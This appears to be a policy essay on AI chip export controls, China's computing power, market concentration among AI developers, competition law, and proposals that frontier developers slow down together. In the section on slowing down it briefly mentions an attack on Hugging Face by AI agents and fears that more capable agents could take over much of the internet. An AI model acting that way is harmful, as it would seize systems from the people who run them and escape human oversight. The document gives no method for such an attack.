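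By early December, customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, by SemiAnalysis's count (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole*, 2026). Nvidia had reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks had suspended related loans. These reactions go further than the rule, which requires licences but bans nothing outright. Companies may resume some of the business once they know how readily BIS grants licences.

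### How much computing China has

At the end of 2025, the five big American owners of AI chips had about 14 times as much computing power as Chinese companies, according to Epoch AI's count of chip ownership. This is the simplest evidence that the controls matter, but the count leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, the two main ways around the controls.

Nanos and colleagues state that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which implies much more smuggling than many people had assumed. At 1.25 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server, that would be about 1.2 million H100s, slightly more than the total Epoch AI counted Chinese companies as owning. The comparison is rough because the smuggling total runs to a later date than Epoch AI's count and newer chips do more work for the same power. But if even half of that total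 is right, official figures for China's computing power are badly incomplete.

The prices Chinese buyers pay suggest that the controls still limit their supply of chips. Downing reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million on the black market. Smugglers get some chips through, but buyers would not pay so much if they could get enough of them.

Rhodium Group compares the computing installed in the United States with all the computing available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It expects the United States to have six or seven times as much in 2027 without strict enforcement, and 12 times as much if smuggling, unlicensed rental and H200 sales end. Renting and smuggling may therefore explain much of why the American lead is 14-fold in computing owned but only about sixfold in computing available, although the two figures are for different years.

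Domestic chips now meet most of the legal demand in China, and TrendForce forecasts that they will make up 79 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2026. That share overstates China's independence from foreign chips because it excludes servers smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia.

#### From chips to months

A country can have capable models despite a shortage of chips. In 2026, the best Chinese models, which are open-weight, trailed the best closed American models by about four to seven months on most public tests. A simple calculation suggests why a large gap in computing power might produce only a small gap in time.

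Suppose algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and China's computing triples each year. What China can do with its chips then grows 18-fold a year. If the United States has G times as much compute, China reaches today's American level after:

ln G ÷ ln 18 years

A sixfold gap gives 0.62 years, or about seven months. Each doubling of the gap adds roughly three months, so a twelvefold gap gives about ten months.

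The calculation assumes that Chinese developers get new methods as soon as American developers do and spend the same share of their compute on their best model. The delay would be longer if methods were kept secret or if strict enforcement slowed the growth of China's computing, and distillation would shorten it. Still, the result shows that chip controls can plausibly reduce how many models a country trains and how many people or agents can use them, and delay the most capable models. They do much less to keep any particular ability out of the country permanently, because a finished model is easy to copy and needs few chips to run.

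### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to American chips after 2022. The controls also changed too often to allow a clean comparison. Chinese developers could legally buy H800s for a year and H20s for longer, and could rent the best chips abroad until November 2026. The evidence so far is therefore about controls with these gaps.

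China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls, so some of the rise in Huawei's sales would have happened without them. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying chips that Washington was willing to sell, so not all of Nvidia's lost sales were due to American rules.

Export controls on chipmaking machines take longer to show results than controls on chips. A Chinese factory can keep using equipment it bought in 2024 for many years, so the controls affect it only when it needs to expand or move to a finer process. If China's chips fall further behind in 2028, people may disagree about whether a rule from 2023 was the cause.

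The November rule may be a better test. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to prevent distillation could widen the gap between the leading Chinese and American models through 2027. The case for chip controls will look much weaker if the gap stays at a few months even with strict enforcement. If the gap widens, it will be hard to separate the effect of the chip controls from that of the efforts against distillation.

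### Buying time or building a rival

Supporters argue that the controls have slowed China's frontier developers and kept them dependent on American chips. Chinese companies have been willing to rent chips in Malaysia and pay black-market prices, which supports this argument. So does a 2024 complaint from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that chip restrictions were a bigger problem for the company than money. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others believe the United States has limited time to use its lead. They think AI may soon automate much of AI research, so whoever is ahead then could greatly extend their lead. They also argue that the United States can risk slowing its own developers for safety only if China slows down too.

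Critics of the controls argue that they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy inferior domestic chips, which gave Huawei and its suppliers the customers they needed to improve. Huang has long argued that it is better to keep China's developers using American chips and the software that goes with them. Rhodium Group adds that opponents of tighter controls tend to see the automation of AI research as another step in normal development, in which case a lead of a few months is worth little.

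Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Nvidia earns money from the sales, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Rhodium Group, which advises clients on China, tried to put numbers on the two policies. It estimated how many times as much computing the United States would have as Chinese firms in 2030:

| Policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
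|---|---|---|
| Allow rental through large US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If China's production would grow at the same rate under either policy, strict controls preserve a larger American lead. But if the critics are right that strict controls cause the faster growth and a looser policy would keep it slow, the United States would have five times as much computing as China by 2030 under either policy. Strict controls would then only give it a larger lead before 2030.

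The critics' assumption is probably too strong. Tang and Tran found that China continued to pursue its own chips after the United States offered it H200s. Its factories are also held back more by shortages of machines and memory than by a lack of customers. This makes controls on machines easier to defend than controls on chips. They limit the production that a ban on chip sales encourages, and China has no EUV machine of its own to switch to.

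The controls also burden allies. The Diffusion Rule would have put Poland, Portugal and many other EU members under quotas that did not apply to France and Germany, and several of the affected countries protested. The November rule now favours American data-centre companies over local ones in five friendly countries. In *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, warns that the rule will reduce demand for AI computing across South-East Asia. Malaysia is considering its own law to supervise data centres and their chips. If Malaysia enforces such a law well, it would help the United States track chips that BIS has struggled to track alone. The November rule relies more on pressure than on such cooperation, since BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

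### China's counter-controls

China also has a chokepoint, because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and motors in factory machines. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium, two other metals used in electronics, to the United States one day after BIS announced new controls on memory and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths, and some carmakers soon had to stop production lines.

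In October 2025 China announced a much broader set of rules. They would have applied to foreign products in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, and to some goods made abroad with Chinese technology. This approach copied the logic of the American foreign direct product rule. China would have reviewed licence applications related to advanced chips individually.

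The two governments then bargained over the controls. China suspended the October rules for a year. In exchange for access to magnets, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already listed. The rule was meant to stop blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it.

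China's commerce ministry has so far responded to the November 2026 rule by threatening unspecified countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

A month earlier, on 16 October, the ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source releases. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposed controls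 would not cover most of the ways foreigners use Chinese AI. They would give China a legal basis for withholding future models but have little effect on open models already downloaded.

China's use of rare earths as leverage has also encouraged other countries to find alternatives. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs America's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Chinese companies are making the same kind of investment in chips, and customers who once preferred Nvidia now help pay for Huawei's next design. This is already weakening American control in chip design, but a Chinese rival to ASML's EUV machines is probably still years away.

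## The dangers of concentrated control over AI

The United States can withhold AI chips because so few companies make them. Small numbers also make ordinary oversight easier, because a regulator can know every frontier developer by name and check their reports against the records of a handful of cloud companies. But concentration also raises concerns about power. Discussing an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Quartz wrote, "Power scales faster than institutions do." Those few companies can raise prices, turn customers away and decide what everyone else's AI will refuse to do, and the governments that host them can cut off other countries.

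### Why AI development concentrates

A developer's average cost per answer falls as it sells more:

average cost = F ÷ q + c

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one company can serve it more cheaply than several could. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to create, each answer costs another 0.15 cents to generate, and customers want 100 billion answers. One developer can supply them all for 1.15 cents each. If five developers each create such a model and split the customers evenly, each answer costs 5.15 cents.

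The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, but they expected intense competition among less capable models. The tendency towards monopoly is weaker if demand grows faster than the cost of training. If customers wanted 10 trillion answers, one developer could supply them for 0.16 cents each and five developers could do so for 0.20 cents each, so five could survive fairly easily.

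In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among the leading developers but saw two threats to it. The first is that the market might tip, meaning that a small lead grows until one company has nearly the whole market. A popular product could cause this by collecting conversations that help improve its next version. The second is vertical integration, in which a company at one stage of the business also controls another.

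Supply deals between cloud companies and developers are a partial form of vertical integration. The cloud company invests in the developer, which agrees to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. The developer gets access to scarce chips, and the cloud company gets a large customer and a share of any profits. A newcomer without such a partner has to find the money and the chips separately.

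### How well the theory fits

No developer had a monopoly at the end of 2026, and the leaders could still change places quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of that year, according to Epoch AI. Deals for computing power have also become less exclusive. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft, signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic, which already used Amazon and Google, added CoreWeave.

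Open-weight models a few months behind the frontier limit what the leading developers can charge for older abilities. Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition, because even a monopolist may cut prices when its costs fall. But prices for a given ability fall fastest just after it first appears, as one would expect if rivals were catching up. Vipra and Korinek's forecast of intense competition behind the frontier has therefore held up better than their forecast of a natural monopoly at the frontier.

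The trend in compute is less reassuring. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's triples, as in Epoch AI's illustration, their 20 per cent share becomes, after five years:

0.20 × (4 ÷ 3)^5 ≈ 0.84

Epoch AI rounds this to about 80 per cent. The growth rates have some basis, since OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year through 2025 and the world's compute tripled in 2025. But the result is sensitive to these rates. If the two companies' compute grew 3.5-fold a year instead, their share after five years would be 43 per cent.

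Epoch AI calculates that once the two companies had taken most of the chips, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

### Market power

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of its products, was about 75 per cent in its 2025 financial year. That is very high for a hardware company and suggests that customers had few good alternatives. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting chips had risen by about 30 per cent that year, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. The increase hurts smaller developers and universities, although prices would also rise in a competitive market if demand outran supply.

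A case from June 2025 shows market power more directly. Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool company, with less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Anthropic had its own coding tool, so it was both Windsurf's supplier and its competitor. Windsurf could still get Claude through other providers, but it had to find capacity quickly.

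### One failure, many users

AI models with different flaws can still fail together if they share infrastructure. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted Snapchat, several British banks and the AI search service Perplexity, among many others. Some services took most of the day to recover. A hospital that pays for two AI models as a precaution gets little protection from such an outage if both run in the same data centre.

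More cloud companies would reduce this risk only if customers spread their work among them, which costs money and takes staff. Bank regulators already ask which outside suppliers a bank could not do without, and they could ask the same about AI models and the cloud services that run them.

### Regulators that rely on companies

American lawmakers chose the 10^26 FLOP threshold without knowing which models it would cover. They learned that it did not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026 only because Kaplan voluntarily disclosed this.

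Such dependence can end badly, as it did in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in two crashes, which killed 346 people. The agency had far more experience with aircraft than any regulator has with AI. It could easily find the large aircraft makers because there were only two in the world, but it still lacked an independent source of facts.

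### Companies that can resist rules

In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The fund's first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. About a month after that announcement, the governor signed a softened version of the bill. Much of the industry had already lobbied against the bill for months, so the timing does not prove that the fund had any effect.

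Governments can also come to depend on companies for basic functions. In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, and Elon Musk refused. SpaceX now owns a frontier AI developer.

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred the US military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Many people who worry about companies overruling elected governments would still have wanted Anthropic to refuse. The case also shows that a powerful state, unlike most countries, has ways to punish a company that resists it.

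### Countries without chips or developers

University of Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only about 30 countries had data centres specialised for AI. The rest have to rely on data centres abroad, where another country's law applies. Even countries with these data centres usually depend on American chip designers, and the rules on who may buy their chips have changed repeatedly since 2022.

A dispute of this kind has already arisen over cloud software. In May 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

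An open-weight model gives a country similar protection, because no foreign company can switch off a copy running on local computers. The country still needs chips, and it may get new versions only as long as the developer chooses to publish them. Much of this protection in 2026 comes from Chinese models, so a government that uses them may still depend on foreign developers, though to a lesser degree.

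### Competition law

Competition authorities have examined the main deals between cloud companies and AI developers, with few results.

| Authority | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic | A staff report in January 2025 described risks to competition but did not decide whether anyone had broken the law |
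| UK Competition and Markets Authority | The same deals, and Microsoft's with Mistral and Inflection | It had closed all five reviews by March 2025 without requiring changes |
| European Commission | Microsoft's investment in OpenAI | It concluded in 2024 that the investment was not a merger |

The FTC's staff found that some deals with AI developers gave cloud companies rights to be consulted, a share of revenue and access to sensitive technical information. These deals also made it more expensive for the developers to change clouds. But merger law mainly covers cases where one company has gained control of another. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Britain's competition authority still found that it had not gained enough control for merger law to apply. A company can therefore gain a great deal of influence over a developer without a merger that regulators can block.

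Courts can also act against a company that abuses a dominant position. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google, which had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app. Google also had to share some search data with competitors, but it could keep its Chrome browser. The judge was cautious partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Wheeler and Baer (2025), in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, argue that the case shows the need for new, forward-looking rules. The government had filed the case in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

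The American agencies may also be losing the capacity for such cases. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said applicants there no longer needed the substantial profile once required, which he presented as good for young lawyers.

More competition can make oversight harder. A developer that divides its work among six clouds depends less on any one of them, but no single cloud company can see how much compute the developer uses in total, so a regulator would have to combine six sets of records. Competition also gives developers a reason to release models before they have finished testing them. Bans on exclusive contracts, or on clouds favouring their own models, seem worthwhile despite these drawbacks. Breaking up a frontier developer would be much riskier, because the successor companies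 might all be able to train dangerous models.

### Public compute and shared governance

Public computing reduces dependence without requiring a lawsuit. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens with a public supercomputer, so the usual rule gives:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

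This is below the European threshold for systemic risk, and the model was well behind the most capable models when it was released. It shows that a small country can train a useful model whose data and methods anyone can inspect. The model makes Switzerland less dependent on foreign developers, but not on foreign chipmakers, because the supercomputer still runs on Nvidia chips.

A public cluster is fairly easy to supervise because its owner has the records and can set conditions. The bigger problem arises if governments build many clusters large enough for frontier training. The EU announced plans in 2025 for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in under a month. Each site would need the same security and checks as a private one, and the government that funded it might be reluctant to report problems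 there.

Communities could also run AI resources themselves. Garrido-Merchán calls this commons-governed AI and classifies it by the resource people share (data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, or energy) and by how they govern it. The governance categories come from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations without private owners or state control. She found that their users limited who could take part and made their own rules. The table applies her eight principles to a hypothetical computing cluster shared by 20 universities.

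| Ostrom's principle | Possible rule for the cluster |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only members may use the chips |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Members get time in proportion to what they contribute |
| Collective choice | Members vote on changes to the rules |
| Monitoring | Auditors who answer to the members check the usage records |
| Graduated sanctions | A first breach brings a warning, and later ones cost chip time |
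| Conflict resolution | A panel settles disputes quickly and cheaply |
| Right to organise | The government recognises the members' agreement |
| Nested layers | Each university divides its own share among its researchers |

These rules suit compute much better than open weights, because members can exclude a user who breaks the rules, but nobody can take back a model that a member has misused. Garrido-Merchán acknowledges other problems, including free-riding and "openwashing", in which a company calls a model open while withholding much of what people need to study it. The largest is the compute bottleneck, since a commons still has to obtain chips.

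Spreading AI capability also adds developers to supervise. As an illustration, if each developer had a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one accident would be about 5 per cent with five developers and 39 per cent with 50. Having fewer developers is not necessarily safer, because an accident at a dominant one might affect many more people. But the higher chance of an accident is still a reason to share access to models, evaluation and modest amounts of compute more readily than the ability to train frontier models.

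### Slowing down together

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the frontier developers agree to slow down. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a similar but more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He did not want training to stop, but thought that even one or two extra years of safety research before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

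The plan has three parts:

- Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

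An agreement among AI developers to slow down is conceivable because there are few of them. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, so each wants assurance that the others will slow down too. Five companies form only ten pairs that have to trust each other, whereas 50 would form 1,225. Placing evaluators inside five companies is also practical. Without evaluators, a developer could delay its public releases while still developing new models internally as fast as it can.

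The proposals became more specific in November, though 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026) notes that Pachocki did not say where his common limits should start or when they should take effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the pace of development and AI's role in improving itself.

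Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are short, but they required some sacrifice from the company and did not depend on its rivals doing the same.

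*People must remain in control of the future*, a statement OpenAI's leaders published the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The two aims conflict if the limits require competitors to act together. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has described three industry proposals to employees, and predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get all the frontier developers to agree.

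The type of limit affects who benefits. If every developer slows down by the same proportion, the leader keeps its place. A fixed ceiling stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, so the leader gives up more by supporting a ceiling. But either kind of limit could hurt newcomers if proving compliance is expensive.

#### What competition law allows

American law lets a company slow its own AI development, but an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on this basis, arguing that the companies had agreed to a slowdown that would reduce the value of those subscriptions.

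The plaintiffs must prove there was an agreement. They point to the leaders' public replies to Amodei and to a July statement in which senior employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Public approval of an idea is weak evidence of a deal, though courts can infer one from how companies behave afterwards.

Safety is a weak legal defence for companies that agree not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court held that the law does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. Agreements about technology can also be illegal in Europe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust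 better than the law required.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for a waiver before starting them. Some lawyers also see room to start without one. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that almost none of the competition experts on its panel wanted Congress to write an exemption. Many did want guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan and states whether it intends to challenge it.

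Shared test methods and warnings about accidents should fit within existing law fairly easily. A joint cap on capability is much riskier legally. Legislation would avoid that risk, because companies that obey the same statute don't have to agree with each other. Even the plaintiffs accept that developers may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The AI companies seeking an antitrust exemption are unlikely to get it soon. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would support one. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that request regulation and exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration saw the companies' request for a broad exemption as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

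#### Why critics distrust the developers

Amodei proposed a slowdown when his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the industry to police itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection is right about voluntary evaluators, whom a company can ask to leave, but applies less to the law that Amodei proposed in November.

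In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The companies' motives are hard to establish, and a company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public. It is more useful to ask who sets the limit, who can inspect the companies, and what happens to a company that exceeds the limit.

By that standard, the White House's September agreement with the industry is weak. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary accord between President Trump and six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

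Other critics object to Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low, but he supports much of the proposed law and agrees with Amodei that it should leave states free to go further and should not protect compliant companies from lawsuits.

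An agreement among American developers would also leave out their Chinese competitors, whose best models trail by only a few months on most tests. The Americans could lose their lead if they paused together for longer than that. Amodei wants to slow China's developers too, and he has asked Congress to pass three bills, including the Chip Security Act, that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking machines.
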